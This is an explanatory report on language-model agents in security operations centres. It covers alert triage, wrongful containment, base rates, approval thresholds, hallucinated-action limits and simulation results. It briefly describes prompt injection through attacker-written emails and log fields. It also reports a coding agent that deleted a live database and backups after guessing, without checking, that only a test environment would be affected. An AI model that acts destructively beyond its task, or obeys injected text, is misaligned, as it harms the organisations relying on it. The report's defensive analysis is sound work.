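# AI agents in security operations centres: wrongful containment, prompt injection, evidence integrity and least privilege

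## What AI agents do in a security operations centre

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team and tools that watch an organisation's computer systems for attacks and respond to them. Its work starts with alerts, which are automatic notices of suspicious activity on a machine, account or network. Analysts decide which alerts point to real attacks, then limit the damage by cutting off the machine, account, process, file or address involved. This step is called containment. Security vendors now sell SOC agents, which are language models connected to security tools. These agents investigate alerts and may propose or take actions. An agent that can take actions can also cause wrongful containment, which means that it cuts off something harmless or that the containment does more damage than the attack.

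The usual argument for agents is the number of alerts, though estimates of that number vary widely. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) reports that enterprises face more than 3,000 alerts a day and that many organisations leave nearly half uninvestigated. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026), a survey of 250 people for a company that sells a SOC agent, gives a median of roughly 100 a day. Even 100 alerts, at twenty minutes each, would fill four analysts' eight-hour shifts.

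### The path of one alert

In a hypothetical case, an employee in an accounts department opens an emailed document. The word processor then starts a command-line program, which connects to an unfamiliar internet address.

The laptop runs endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which records activity on each machine and can isolate the machine or stop a process. The EDR software records the time, the user, the command and the program that launched it. This record is a log event, one of millions. A copy goes to the SIEM (security information and event management system), which collects logs from many sources and raises alerts from them. One SIEM rule is triggered when an office program starts a command-line program that then opens an outside connection. The events on the laptop match this rule, so the SIEM raises an alert. EDR software can also raise alerts directly. In a survey by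 SANS (2025), a training institute for security staff, 85% of respondents named endpoint alerts as their primary trigger for response.

The alert contains little beyond the matching events, so an analyst looks up who uses the laptop, who sent the document, whether other machines have contacted the address, and whether the IT department had planned any work that day. This step is called enrichment. The analyst then reaches a verdict of either true positive, meaning a real attack, or false positive, meaning harmless activity that matched the rule. Suppose the sender's domain is two days old and nobody in IT recognises the command. The analyst calls the alert a true positive, isolates the laptop and disables the employee's account. In recovery, staff remove the malicious program or rebuild the machine, reset the password, and then lift the containment so that the employee can work again.

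### Playbooks and agents

SOCs automated parts of this path long before language models. Security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) software runs playbooks, which are fixed sequences of steps. A playbook for the case above might check the address against a list of known malicious addresses, isolate the laptop if it finds a match, and open a ticket if it does not. The playbook's author writes every branch in advance, so a tester can list all the routes through it.

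An agent chooses its steps as it goes. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, describe a loop in which the agent observes the current state, selects an action, executes it and reasons over the result before it selects another. In a SOC the loop works roughly as follows:

1. An ordinary program gives the model the alert, its instructions and a list of tools, such as a SIEM search or an EDR lookup.
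2. The model produces a request to use one of the tools.
3. The program runs the request and adds the result to the model's input.
4. The model produces either another request or a verdict with its reasons.

In the invented case, the agent might first query the EDR software for the program that started the command, then search the SIEM for the address. Suppose the search shows forty other laptops contacting the same address within the hour. This could be a spreading attack or a software rollout, and a query to the IT department's change calendar would show which. A playbook runs that query only if its author thought to include it. An agent can run it without being told to, but it can also omit it, and two runs on the same alert may take different steps.

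Agents also take in free text. Microsoft contrasts its phishing agent with "static rules or predefined inputs" because a language model can assess an email's purpose. But outsiders write the emails and can influence many log fields. This allows prompt injection, in which someone places text in data a model reads to change what the model concludes or does.

The two forms of automation can overlap. A playbook can call an agent for one step, and an agent can start a playbook. The buyer of a product described as "agentic" still has to find out whether the agent or a playbook carries out the containment.

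### Reading, judging and changing

An agent may have three powers, which carry different risks. It may read data by querying logs, mailboxes and staff directories. A mistaken query changes nothing, but it can expose private data. The agent may also mark alerts as true or false and close them. Finally, it may change systems, which includes containment.

Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent, part of its Defender security products, has the first two. The permissions Microsoft lists let it read security data and manage alerts, and for email alerts also read the messages. They do not let it isolate a machine or disable an account. Microsoft recommends creating a separate identity for the agent, but a customer may connect an existing user account instead, and the agent then inherits all of that account's permissions. Connecting an administrator's account could therefore give the agent powers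 its task does not require. This would violate least privilege, the principle that a program should hold only the permissions its task needs, and only for as long as it needs them.

Nie and colleagues reviewed 100 peer-reviewed papers on security agents, published between January 2023 and March 2026. They concluded that researchers have built agents that can act, but not yet agents with limited authority or behaviour that can be audited. The review covers agents that find and repair software flaws as well as SOC agents, so the conclusion is about security agents in general.

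### Common containment actions

Each containment action interrupts something different, and staff can reverse some far more completely than others.

| Action | What it interrupts | How staff undo it | What they may not get back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate host | The machine's network traffic, usually except its link to the EDR service | Release the machine from the EDR console | Work and transactions that needed the machine in the meantime |
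| Disable account | New sign-ins by the user, and by any service or scheduled job that uses the account | Re-enable the account | Jobs that failed while the account was off |
| Revoke session | Existing sign-ins, sometimes after a delay while issued access tokens expire | The user signs in again | Unsaved work |
| Kill process | The running program and whatever depends on it | Start the program again | The contents of its memory |
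| Quarantine file | Programs that need the file | Restore the file from the quarantine store | The file, once the store's retention period ends |
| Delete file | Programs that need the file | Restore a backup | The file, if no backup exists |
| Block address | All traffic to and from the address, including harmless services that share it | Remove the block | Connections and orders that failed |

Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* explains that staff re-enable accounts and release machines from a single page in Microsoft Defender, the Action center. Other automation can also undo containment by accident. Microsoft warns that a script that keeps every current employee's account enabled may re-enable an account that Defender disabled during an attack.

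### What products do without approval

Microsoft's triage agent can close alerts without an analyst. It starts when a supported alert appears, resolves the alert if it judges it a false positive, and leaves the incident open for an analyst to investigate and act on if it judges the alert malicious. In the May 2026 documentation, this behaviour was generally available for emails that users report as suspicious and in preview for some cloud and identity alerts. The agent can close a large share of reported emails this way, since Microsoft claims on its Tech Community blog and forum site that more than 90% of them turn out to be false positives in most organisations.

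Containment without approval comes from automatic attack disruption, a separate Defender feature that existed before the triage agent. It can cut off a device or suspend an account during an attack. Microsoft's configuration guide, in a copy from June 2026, recommends the "Full" automation level, but the "Semi" level, despite its name, also lets attack disruption act without manual approval. To exempt a group of devices, an administrator must set that group to no automated response, which Microsoft advises for only a limited number of devices. An organisation that tightly restricts its language-model agent may therefore already have automatic containment running alongside it.

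In November 2026 Microsoft announced Perception, a platform that brings its security agents together. Business Standard's *Microsoft Perception joins AI cybersecurity push by OpenAI, Anthropic, more* reports that Microsoft's alert triage and attack investigation agents are generally available. Perception's playbooks can start automatically when an incident meets conditions the customer has set, but the customer's team must approve high-impact actions. Microsoft says customers also decide which actions need approval, so the protection depends on which ones they choose.

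CrowdStrike, a large EDR vendor, leaves still more to the customer. According to its product page, customers of *Charlotte Agentic SOAR* can set a separate autonomy level for each workflow, from human approval to fully autonomous execution, and the product logs every agent action. These are vendor claims, and they don't show how many customers choose the more autonomous settings.

Sophos runs security monitoring for other companies. Its regional security chief, Aaron Bugal, told PCQuest that autonomous functions review, resolve and close more than 50% of the cases in its managed service. He also said that some protective steps, such as preventing a user from opening new sessions, can begin before an investigation ends. He did not show in the interview how many of the cases were closed correctly.

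### How many organisations use them

Surveys consistently find that AI is common in SOCs but rarely acts independently. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports that 79% of 444 practitioners use AI or machine-learning tools, 36% as part of a defined workflow and 43% outside one. The 79% includes any analyst who uses a machine-learning tool or consults a chatbot, so it does not measure how many use agents.

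*2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) addresses autonomy more directly. Among 536 practitioners, 78% used AI in their security strategy, up from 50% a year earlier. Of those users, 7% described their deployment as fully autonomous, or about one in twenty of the whole sample. Automated incident response was a use for 39%, but that figure does not separate actions that wait for approval from those that do not. Bromiley works for Prophet Security, the SOC-agent company behind Kohgadai's survey, and SANS (2026) lists Microsoft, Google and twelve other companies as sponsors. If anything, those interests make the survey's unfavourable results more credible. Significant shortcomings when AI detects or responds to threats were reported by 63% of practitioners, and about two-thirds said that AI guidance had misled them at least once in the past year.

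In *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a survey by the security vendor Darktrace, 14% of respondents let AI act independently, including some remediation, while 70% let it act only with human approval and 13% let it only recommend. The survey covered 1,500 security professionals, according to Security Boulevard's *Navigating the AI Revolution in Cybersecurity* (2026). Among chief information security officers, 18% reported independent action, compared with 9% of threat analysts, who work with the tools every day. Darktrace suspects that executives overestimate what their organisations have deployed. If so, the true figure is probably nearer to the analysts'.

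### Two opposite errors

An agent can contain something harmless, or it can close an alert about a real attack. Changing how much suspicion the agent needs before it acts makes one of these errors less common and tends to make the other more common.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that 10 of 1,000 alerts are real attacks, and that the agent contains whatever it judges malicious. With a low threshold for containment, it catches 9 of the 10 attacks but also flags 5% of the 990 harmless alerts, so about 50 of its 59 containments are wrongful. With a higher threshold, it flags only 1% of the harmless alerts, about 10, but catches only 6 attacks. Raising the threshold therefore cuts wrongful containments from about 50 to about 10, but increases the number of real attacks the agent closes as harmless from 1 to 4.

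The agent's overall accuracy also rises, from about 95% to almost 99%, although it now misses four times as many attacks. An agent that closed every alert unread would score 99%. This is a reason to be careful with accuracy claims such as the figure of over 98% that CrowdStrike advertised for its alert-triage product in February 2025. Buyers need the two error rates separately, measured on alerts like their own.

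Better evidence can reduce both errors, as the change calendar would for the forty laptops. The agent can also pass doubtful alerts to a person, though this takes up analyst time it was meant to save. Neither remedy helps when the verdict is right but containment does more harm than the attack. Munshaw's Sophos article *Where AI in the SOC is actually delivering* quotes the company's product chief, Kyle Falkenhagen, as saying "AI doesn't know your business". It gives the example of a compromised server whose shutdown is technically correct but devastating for revenue because of its timing.

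When unsupervised, Microsoft's triage agent can miss an attack, because the only action it takes alone is closing alerts, while attack disruption can interrupt legitimate work, because it carries out containment on its own. Wrongful containment is usually noticed, because an employee who cannot log in calls the help desk. A wrongly closed alert produces no complaint, and few teams look for such errors systematically. In Bromiley's survey, only 25% tracked recall, the share of real threats that the AI caught.

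## Finding out how an agent comes to contain the wrong system

When an agent cuts off a healthy machine, the repair depends on which step went wrong. Most of the evidence is in the agent's trace, the stored record of its inputs, tool requests, tool results and conclusions. The causes below are listed in the order they can arise, from the first alert to the last action. Several can occur in one incident, and an attacker can cause some of them by placing false details in the logs the agent reads.

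### False alerts from the detector

Suppose a hospital has an agent that can isolate machines, disable accounts and block addresses. A supplier updates the program that sends laboratory results to the wards. The new version unpacks its own code in memory, as some malware does, so the EDR software rates it malicious. The agent receives an alert that already carries this label and may simply repeat it in its verdict. Two signs of this are that the same alert appears on every machine that received the update and that the agent's reasons only restate details from the alert.

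Even an agent that rejects nearly all false alerts will accept many of them, because real attacks are rare. If the hospital's tools raise 10,000 alerts a day, of which 10 are attacks, and the agent judges 90% of the attacks and 1% of the false alerts to be malicious, it will accept 9 attacks and about 100 false alerts a day.

- Attacks judged malicious: 10 × 90% = 9
- Harmless alerts judged malicious: 9,990 × 1% ≈ 100
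- Share of malicious verdicts that are correct: 9 ÷ 109 ≈ 8%

If the agent contained everything it judged malicious, it would make about 100 wrongful containments a day to stop 9 attacks. Catching the tenth attack would raise the share of containments that are correct to only about 9%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise that share to about 47%.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) made this argument about the intrusion detectors of the 1990s. He imagined a small site whose computers write 1,000,000 audit records a day. Two intrusions a day leave ten records each, so 1 record in 50,000 comes from an intruder. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 records for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% would be real, and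 Axelsson expected staff to ignore the alarms.

An agent with permission to act creates the opposite danger, because it may respond to every alert. Axelsson assumed his frequencies, and a SOC agent judges alerts that other tools have already filtered, so his exact rates do not apply. His reasoning still holds wherever attacks are a small share of the alerts the agent judges.

*100 Wrong Verdicts a Day*, a blog post by D3 Security, which sells a SOC agent, also uses 10,000 alerts. It points out that 99% accuracy means 100 wrong verdicts, and describes half of them as real attacks that the agent files as benign. But if only 10 of the alerts were attacks, the agent could miss at most 10, and at least 90 of the wrong verdicts would be harmless activity that it judged malicious.

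*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" as a course between acting on every alarm and ignoring them all.

### Missing information

After reading the alert, the agent gathers evidence, and some of its searches may fail. In the hospital, the agent might look up the night's approved software changes while the change calendar is offline. If the program linking it to the calendar returns an empty list, the agent may take this as proof that nobody approved the laboratory update, and isolate the machines.

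D3 Security argues that a model cannot tell "not found" from "not checked" unless the surrounding software records the difference. Its examples concern missed attacks, where a failed search hides signs of an intruder. In the hospital, the same fault leads to wrongful containment, because the missing record would have cleared the software. The trace shows a timeout, an error or an empty result from a source that normally returns something, followed by a verdict that treats the lack of a result as evidence. D3 recommends against closing an alert automatically when the evidence is incomplete. The same reasoning applies to containment when the decision depends on something the agent did not find.

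An agent can also miss the explanation even when every search succeeds, because the explanation may not be in any tool it can query. Suppose the hospital's IT staff move patient records to a new server at two o'clock on a Sunday morning, during a maintenance window (a period set aside for planned work). The logs show an administrator's account copying millions of files to an unfamiliar machine, which is also what theft would look like. Staff agreed the window by email, and the agent has no access to those messages.

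An employee can usually explain such an incident at once. The activity starts and stops at planned times, and the trace has no record of the agent asking the people who run the system about it. Repeating the searches would not have helped, because the agent needed another source of information or an instruction to ask the server's owner.

### The wrong target

An agent can be right about an attack and still contain the wrong system when it acts on a name or address that has been reassigned or that many people and programs share.

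| Target | How the agent causes harm | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Reused address | An infected laptop had the address at 09:00. By 11:00 the network has assigned it to a ward computer, which the agent isolates. | The alert and the action refer to different hardware identifiers. |
| Shared account | An attacker used an account that also runs nightly jobs on many servers. The agent disables it. | Jobs fail at the same moment on servers that raised no alerts. |
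| Gateway | A whole clinic reaches the hospital's systems through one address. The agent blocks it because of one infected machine. | Traffic from the blocked address belongs to many users. |

A coding agent made a mistake of this kind in 2026. IT Pro's *Nine seconds was all it took* reports the account of Jer Crane, founder of the car-rental software firm PocketOS, who said that the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the firm's live database and backups in nine seconds. The agent was supposed to be doing routine work in a test environment. When it found a mismatched credential, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume.

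When Crane questioned the agent, it said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment and had not checked whether other environments used the same volume. A model's later explanation may not describe what led to the action, so the deletion itself is better evidence than the agent's explanation. Railway, which hosted the database, recovered the data and added a 48-hour window for customers to undo such deletions.

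Ordinary code outside the model can catch some of these errors before an action runs by comparing the proposed target with the device or account in the alert. The code needs to compare permanent identifiers, because an address reassigned to another device would still match.

### Invented indicators

An indicator of compromise is a detail that points to an attack, such as an internet address, a domain name or the fingerprint of a malicious file. A language model can produce an indicator that appears nowhere in its evidence. In the hospital, for example, a laptop might contact an address ending in 17. The agent writes 71 instead, finds that address on a list of malicious ones and isolates the laptop.

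A reviewer can detect this by searching the trace for the exact text of every indicator in the verdict. An invented indicator first appears in the agent's own output. Later results may seem to confirm it, as the list of malicious addresses does here. D3 Security considers fabricated facts rarer than mistakes caused by incomplete evidence, but it gives no counts.

### Responses that do too much

The agent may also identify the attack and the machine correctly, then choose a response that does more damage than the attack. Suppose malware on the hospital's prescription server tries to contact an outside address. Isolating the server would stop prescriptions on every ward. Blocking the address might hold the malware back while staff prepare a replacement server, but would fail if the malware had a second address to try. The choice depends on what the hospital can tolerate, which the security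 logs do not record. Reviewers of such an incident agree with the agent's diagnosis, but find a narrower action it could have taken and no sign that it considered it.

Several small actions can add up to the same result. Suppose four servers handle the hospital's sign-ins, and any two can carry the load. In one afternoon the agent investigates three separate alerts and isolates one server each time. The first two isolations cause no trouble. The third leaves a single server, which cannot carry the load and fails, so nobody can sign in.

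If a separate run of the agent handles each alert, the third run may have no information about the first two isolations. A reviewer who looks at one alert at a time could find every decision reasonable, and would see the pattern only by arranging the containment actions in a timeline for each service.

### Documented cases

Public accounts of wrongful containment are scarce, and the clearest ones do not involve language models. In an undated post in its *Stories from the SOC* series, AT&T describes an incident at a customer that used SentinelOne, an EDR product. The product flagged a program on a server for trying to evade detection, classified it as malicious, then killed and quarantined it. The server had a "Protect" policy, which permits automatic responses. Under a "Detect" policy, the product would only have raised an alert.

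The next morning the customer told AT&T that the program was critical to its business and that nothing should ever stop it. The program had run on the same server for several months. AT&T could not explain why the rating had changed, because SentinelOne's decision logic is proprietary, but suggested that an update to the program or to the detection model could cause such a change.

The case began with a false alert, which caused harm because the policy lacked business context and contained no exception for a critical program. AT&T concludes that a SOC and its customers should decide in advance which systems automated responses must never act on. It doesn't say how long the interruption lasted or how much it cost. AT&T sells monitoring by human analysts, so it had a commercial reason to recommend human review.

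A much larger case dates from 2010, long before SOCs used language models. On 21 April, an update made McAfee's antivirus software mistake svchost.exe, a core part of Windows, for a virus on computers running Windows XP Service Pack 3. The software quarantined or deleted the file, and many machines restarted repeatedly or lost their network connections. The damage was so widespread because many machines received the same update and acted on the false detection without review.

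In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's EDR software crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate. The software had not judged anything on those machines to be malicious or tried to contain anything, so a rule against quarantining core Windows files, which could have prevented the McAfee outage, would not have helped. Releasing each update to a few machines first would have limited both outages.

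*'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) describes a series of outages in November 2026 that affected several large banks and a communications system at the National Security Agency (NSA). It reports that a spokesperson for US Senator Mark Warner's team linked these outages, too, to faulty changes, in this case badly implemented software patches. AI models had sped up the discovery of security flaws, and IT teams were hurrying to fix them. The outages were not wrongful containments, but an executive quoted in the article says that the person who approves a patch sees a recommendation but not the systems the patch will affect. Human approval of containment could share this weakness.

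### Why missing reports are weak evidence

As of November 2026, there appears to be no public, well-documented case of a language-model SOC agent causing an outage, although agents in other roles have caused outages. Futurism's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta* reports that Amazon's in-house AI coding tool made erroneous changes that led to at least two Amazon Web Services outages in 2025. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a catalogue by a data-security vendor, counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without any attacker. That total covers business AI systems in general, so it does not show that a SOC agent caused any of them.

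The lack of reports is little reassurance, because few agents have the power to cause outages and their owners don't have to disclose them. In Bromiley's survey, only about one in twenty practitioners described their AI deployment as fully autonomous, so even a high error rate might have produced few outages by now.

Disclosure is also largely voluntary. In October 2026, US agencies including the NSA published ten practices for handling incidents with AI agents. The practices cover reporting but are voluntary, according to *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026). The Meta incident in Futurism's headline became public through press reports based on internal communications. An agent had given an employee wrong advice, and following it exposed sensitive data to unauthorised engineers for almost two hours.

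An organisation may not know that an agent caused its outage. If the agent works through an employee's account, as Microsoft's triage agent can, its actions may appear in the logs as that employee's. If the agent starts a playbook, the record may show only the playbook.

Kelly (2026), in *88% of UK firms have had an "agentic security incident" in the last year*, reports far more incidents than public cases suggest. The 88% figure comes from ServiceNow, a business-software vendor. It may reflect a broad definition of an incident, and it is not a count of wrongful containments. Still, it makes it harder to treat the few published cases as a complete record.

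### Limits on hallucinated response actions

Two papers from 2026 address a related error called a hallucinated action, in which a model recommends a response that looks plausible but does nothing useful. Both papers, by the same three researchers, offer mathematical limits on how often the error occurs and present their methods as decision support for human operators.

Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, in *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination*, which they presented at the NDSS security conference, divide recovery into six tasks. These are containing the attack, assessing it, preserving evidence, removing the attacker, hardening the system and restoring service. They call an action hallucinated if it leaves the expected remaining recovery time unchanged. If J(s) is that time in state s, and action a leads to state s′, the condition is:

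J(s) − E[J(s′) | a] = 0

Their method has three steps:

1. A fairly small language model, which the researchers trained further on 68,000 mostly synthetic incidents, proposes three actions.
2. The same model simulates the rest of the recovery three times for each action.
3. The program selects the action with the shortest average predicted recovery.

The proof first considers the case where at least one proposal is useful. Provided there are enough simulations for a reliable average, the program is certain to avoid a hallucinated action if:

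δ > 2η‖J‖(‖J̃‖ + 1)

Here δ is the smallest saving in recovery time from any useful action, η is a limit on the model's error in predicting an action's effect (on a scale from 0 to 2), and ‖J‖ and ‖J̃‖ are the longest true and predicted recovery times. The condition is hard to meet: if both times are 10 steps and every useful action saves at least one step, η must stay below 1/220, or about 0.0045.

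The remaining case is that every proposal is hallucinated. If each of N proposals is hallucinated independently with probability h, the probability of this is hᴺ. The researchers estimate h by checking a sample of actions and adding a margin for chance. The paper's sample of 30 actions gives a margin of about 0.28 at 99% confidence. If the measured rate were 20%, the true rate could be as high as 48%, and the limit for three proposals would be 0.48³, or about 11%. More proposals reduce this figure only to the extent that their errors are independent. A model that misunderstands a particular network may repeat the same mistake in every proposal.

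The researchers tested the method on logs from 25 attacks in four public datasets, plus five false positives. Recovery took an average of 13.46 steps, compared with 16.21 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of three larger models from 2025. Each failed in about 3% of recoveries. An ordinary action counted as one step and an action with superfluous parts as two, so the average does not measure downtime or the importance of the services affected. The researchers did not report the false positives separately in the main results, although those cases are the most relevant to wrongful containment. They left testing in a working SOC to future work.

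An action can also be wrongful containment without counting as hallucinated under the paper's definition. The paper's example involves Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in 2021. The model proposes "isolate host" when it has no information about the flaw, and measures aimed at the flaw itself when it does. Isolation still makes progress towards containing the attack, so it would not count as hallucinated, however many people depend on the machine.

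Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model*, use a broader definition. It covers any action that fails to shorten the expected remaining time, including actions that lengthen it. Their examples are patching a vulnerability that does not exist and shutting down a component unrelated to the incident. The model again proposes three actions and predicts the time remaining after each. The program then calculates a consistency score:

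λ = exp(−0.9 × the variance of the three predicted times)

The score is 1 when the predictions agree and falls towards 0 as they diverge. At 0.9 or below, the program abstains and gets feedback from an expert or a digital twin (a virtual copy of the system). The model then proposes new actions. Predictions of 5, 5 and 6 steps give a score of about 0.82, so even this small disagreement makes the program abstain.

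The researchers chose the threshold using 100 sets of proposals from which the program would have selected a hallucinated action. It should let through no more than 5% of new hallucinated selections. This guarantee assumes that the new cases are independent of the 100 and come from the same distribution. An unfamiliar network or a new kind of attack could break that assumption.

In tests on 25 incidents, 2% of the program's actions were hallucinated when it could abstain, compared with 6% when it could not. The program asked for feedback 2.24 times on average, and about half of those requests were unnecessary. The feedback explained why a proposed action was effective or ineffective. In a real SOC, a person or an accurate replica of the network would have to supply it.

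The score compares predicted recovery times, not targets. Three proposals to isolate three different servers would score a perfect 1 if the model predicted the same recovery time for each. Three proposals to isolate the same wrong server could also score 1. Both methods let users add requirements such as keeping a service available, which would include business damage in the calculation, but the tests measured plans mainly by the number of actions needed to recover.

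A later system, described in *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* by Gao, Hammar and Li, also simulates recovery before it acts. It has the further limitation that its simulation cannot represent an action that takes down a service after staff have restored it. The system asks a model to predict which of the six recovery tasks each action will complete, and its prompt allows a task to change from unfinished to finished but never back.

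## Deciding which containment actions may run without approval

Requiring a person to approve every containment action gives an intruder time to spread, but without approval an agent will sometimes cut off a healthy system. The better choice depends on the action, because wrongly isolating one laptop is far less disruptive than wrongly isolating a server that everyone uses to sign in.

### A rule for acting before review

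Suppose an agent proposes to isolate a machine, and an analyst could review the proposal first. Three quantities determine whether the agent should wait:

- p, the probability that the machine is compromised
- B, the loss that acting now, instead of after the review, would prevent if the machine is compromised
- C, the cost of isolating the machine if it is harmless

Assume for now that the analyst always reaches the right verdict. If the machine is compromised, acting now saves B. If it is harmless, acting now costs C, which the analyst would have prevented. The average gain from acting now is therefore:

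pB − (1 − p)C

This is positive when:

p > C / (B + C)

Two examples with invented figures give very different thresholds:

- Laptop, with C at $200 and B at $2,000: 200 ÷ 2,200 ≈ 0.09
- Domain controller, with C at $500,000 and B at $50,000: 500,000 ÷ 550,000 ≈ 0.91

A domain controller checks sign-ins for a Windows network. It is a tier-0 asset, meaning a system the others depend on, so isolating it by mistake could stop work across the organisation. On these figures, the agent should isolate the laptop at once if the chance of compromise is above 1 in 11, but the domain controller only if the chance is above 10 in 11.

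B covers only the damage that happens while an action waits for approval, so it depends on how quickly someone can review the proposal. If an analyst always answered within two minutes, B for the laptop might fall to $200, and its threshold would rise to 0.5. If nobody were on duty overnight, B for the domain controller might rise to $500,000, and its threshold would fall to 0.5. An organisation with no night shift may therefore need an analyst on call, or different settings for day and night.

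C depends on how many people rely on the target and how fast staff can reverse the action. It can also change within an afternoon, as it did with the hospital's four sign-in servers, where only the third isolation did serious harm. An agent that uses one fixed value of C for each server would miss such changes.

The rule compares acting now with waiting, but a narrower action may be better than either. For example, blocking one address might hold back an attack with little disruption while an analyst decides whether to isolate the server.

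### Why a model's confidence cannot stand in for p

Many triage agents attach a confidence between 0 and 1 to each verdict. That number can serve as p only if it is calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 90% of verdicts with a confidence of 0.9 are correct. Language models are often poorly calibrated. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found little difference between models' confidence in their correct and incorrect answers to multiple-choice questions. The models were also more confident in an answer when it was presented as their own than when it was presented as a user's. For some wrong answers, this raised their confidence from close to 0 to as high as 60%.

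*Evidence-Grounded Ensemble Diagnosis of 802.11 Packet Captures* (2026) reports a similar failure in a system that diagnoses wireless-network faults. The model gave a confidence of exactly 0.95 in 71% of its draft diagnoses, however difficult the case. Its confidence scored 0.57 at picking out the cases that needed review, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A score the researchers built from fixed signals outside the model varied much more between cases, but did not reliably predict correct diagnoses either.

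A SOC can estimate p from its own records instead. It would collect past verdicts about one kind of target, establish which targets were really compromised, and calculate the share that were compromised at each confidence level. If 120 of 200 laptops flagged at 0.95 confidence had been compromised, p for the next such laptop would be about 0.6. That share depends on the base rate of attacks and on the model, so the SOC would need a new estimate whenever the mix of alerts or the model changed. In the hospital's alerts, only 8% of verdicts of "malicious" were correct, so a verdict alone would not justify isolating even a laptop.

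Few organisations will have seen enough attacks on domain controllers to estimate p for them. Organisations therefore have the least data on the targets with the highest thresholds, which is a good reason to require approval by default for actions on those targets.

Gaps in the evidence may be a better warning than low confidence. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) tested a triage agent called AIDA on 1,247 alerts, including 225 that concerned attacks. AIDA missed 4 of the 10 attacks for which at least one of its searches returned nothing, but only 3 of the other 215. These numbers are small, but an agent's software can easily detect an empty search and send the case to a person.

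### A simulation of automatic containment

Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, compared automatic containment with human review in a simulated company of 200 people and 343 devices. The company, designed from Google's public descriptions of its own systems, produced about 415,000 log events a day from 35 sources. The simulation included 26 types of attack, along with harmless activity that resembled them, such as engineers using emergency access during an outage.

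Detection software combined weak signals into alerts. A language model then received each alert with up to 25 of the events behind it and details such as the user's role and usual hours. It classified the alert as "malicious", "benign" or "needs review" and gave a confidence score. A benign verdict with a score of 0.7 or more closed the alert. The main test covered 36 simulated hours after a warm-up period. The company suffered 73 attacks in that time, and the detection software raised alerts about 39.

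An attack counted as lost if the model closed every alert about it.

| Set-up | False alerts a day that reached analysts | Detected attacks lost, out of 39 |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 32.7 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 2.7 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite with a policy gate | 7.3 | 11 |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 12 |
| Gemini 4 as an agent that runs its own searches | 9.3 | 9 |

The two models removed about 90% of the false alerts, but also missed 31% to 44% of the attacks that the company had already detected. A policy gate, which is ordinary code outside the model that checks each proposed action, recovered 6 of the 17 attacks that flash-lite had missed. It let the model close an alert only if the model's confidence was at least 0.9 and the detection software's own risk score was below 0.9. The gate also sent analysts 4.6 more false alerts a day.

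Canale then built a fuller system with better detection that sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts. In three runs it detected 127 of 209 attacks, and only 25 of those depended on the model's verdict. Gemini 4 lost none of the 25, though it lost four attacks in three further runs. A small model he trained for the task lost 15 of the 25. Its stated confidence was 0.9 on every answer, because every example in its training data had that value, so the gate's confidence test never stopped it. A version trained for longer lost none because its verdicts were cautious, but its stated confidence was also always 0.9 and so still carried no information.

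The Gemini models' confidence varied but was not well calibrated. Canale measured it with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. The two models scored 0.25 and 0.18.

The response experiment fed a triage model's verdicts on the 73 attacks into a simulator with three policies. Under the first, a person reviewed every alert, after a delay that reflected working hours. Under the second, a malicious verdict at a confidence of 0.8 or more isolated the target at once, a benign verdict closed the alert, and a person reviewed the rest. The third policy raised the threshold for isolation to 0.95.

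| Policy | Attacks contained | Median time to contain | Reviews a day | Automatic actions a day | Wrongful actions a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human review of every alert | 32 | 28.7 minutes | 76 | None | Not given |
| Automatic at 0.8 | 17 | 8.9 minutes | 6 | 16 | 2 |
| Automatic at 0.95 | Not given | Not given | Not given | 14 | 1.3 |

Automatic containment had a median time about three times as fast as human review, but it contained only about half as many attacks. Much of that shortfall probably arose because the policy also let a benign verdict close a case without review. An organisation could let the agent isolate machines on a malicious verdict while people check the benign ones. Canale did not test that combination, which would need many more than 6 reviews a day. The two median times cover different sets of attacks, so part of the gain in speed may reflect which attacks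 the automatic policy caught.

The results at the two thresholds differ too little to support choosing one over the other. Over 36 hours, the daily averages work out to 3 wrongful actions out of 24 at the lower threshold and 2 out of 21 at the higher one. With the higher threshold, the company avoided one wrongful isolation but gave up two correct ones.

At the lower threshold, 21 of the 24 targets (about 88%) were compromised. That share is far above the laptop's threshold of 0.09 but below the domain controller's 0.91, and the stricter policy's 90% also falls just short of the latter. The share would be much lower in a real company, because the simulated one had about 49 attacks a day. With only one attack a day, two wrongful isolations would outnumber the correct ones.

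Canale does not identify the model behind these verdicts or say whether the simulated reviewers ever made mistakes. He concludes that automatic action suits a narrow set of cases with high confidence and a small blast radius, where an action can affect few systems and people. The triage results support the same caution about closing alerts automatically.

### The cost of waiting

The argument for containing intrusions quickly is that some intruders spread fast. CrowdStrike (2026) reports that criminal intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first system they accessed to another, a period known as breakout time. The fastest took 27 seconds. CrowdStrike calculates that intruders were 65% faster than in 2024. In Canale's simulation, half of the containments under human review took longer than 28.7 minutes. Many of those would have come too late to stop an intruder of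 average speed from reaching a second machine.

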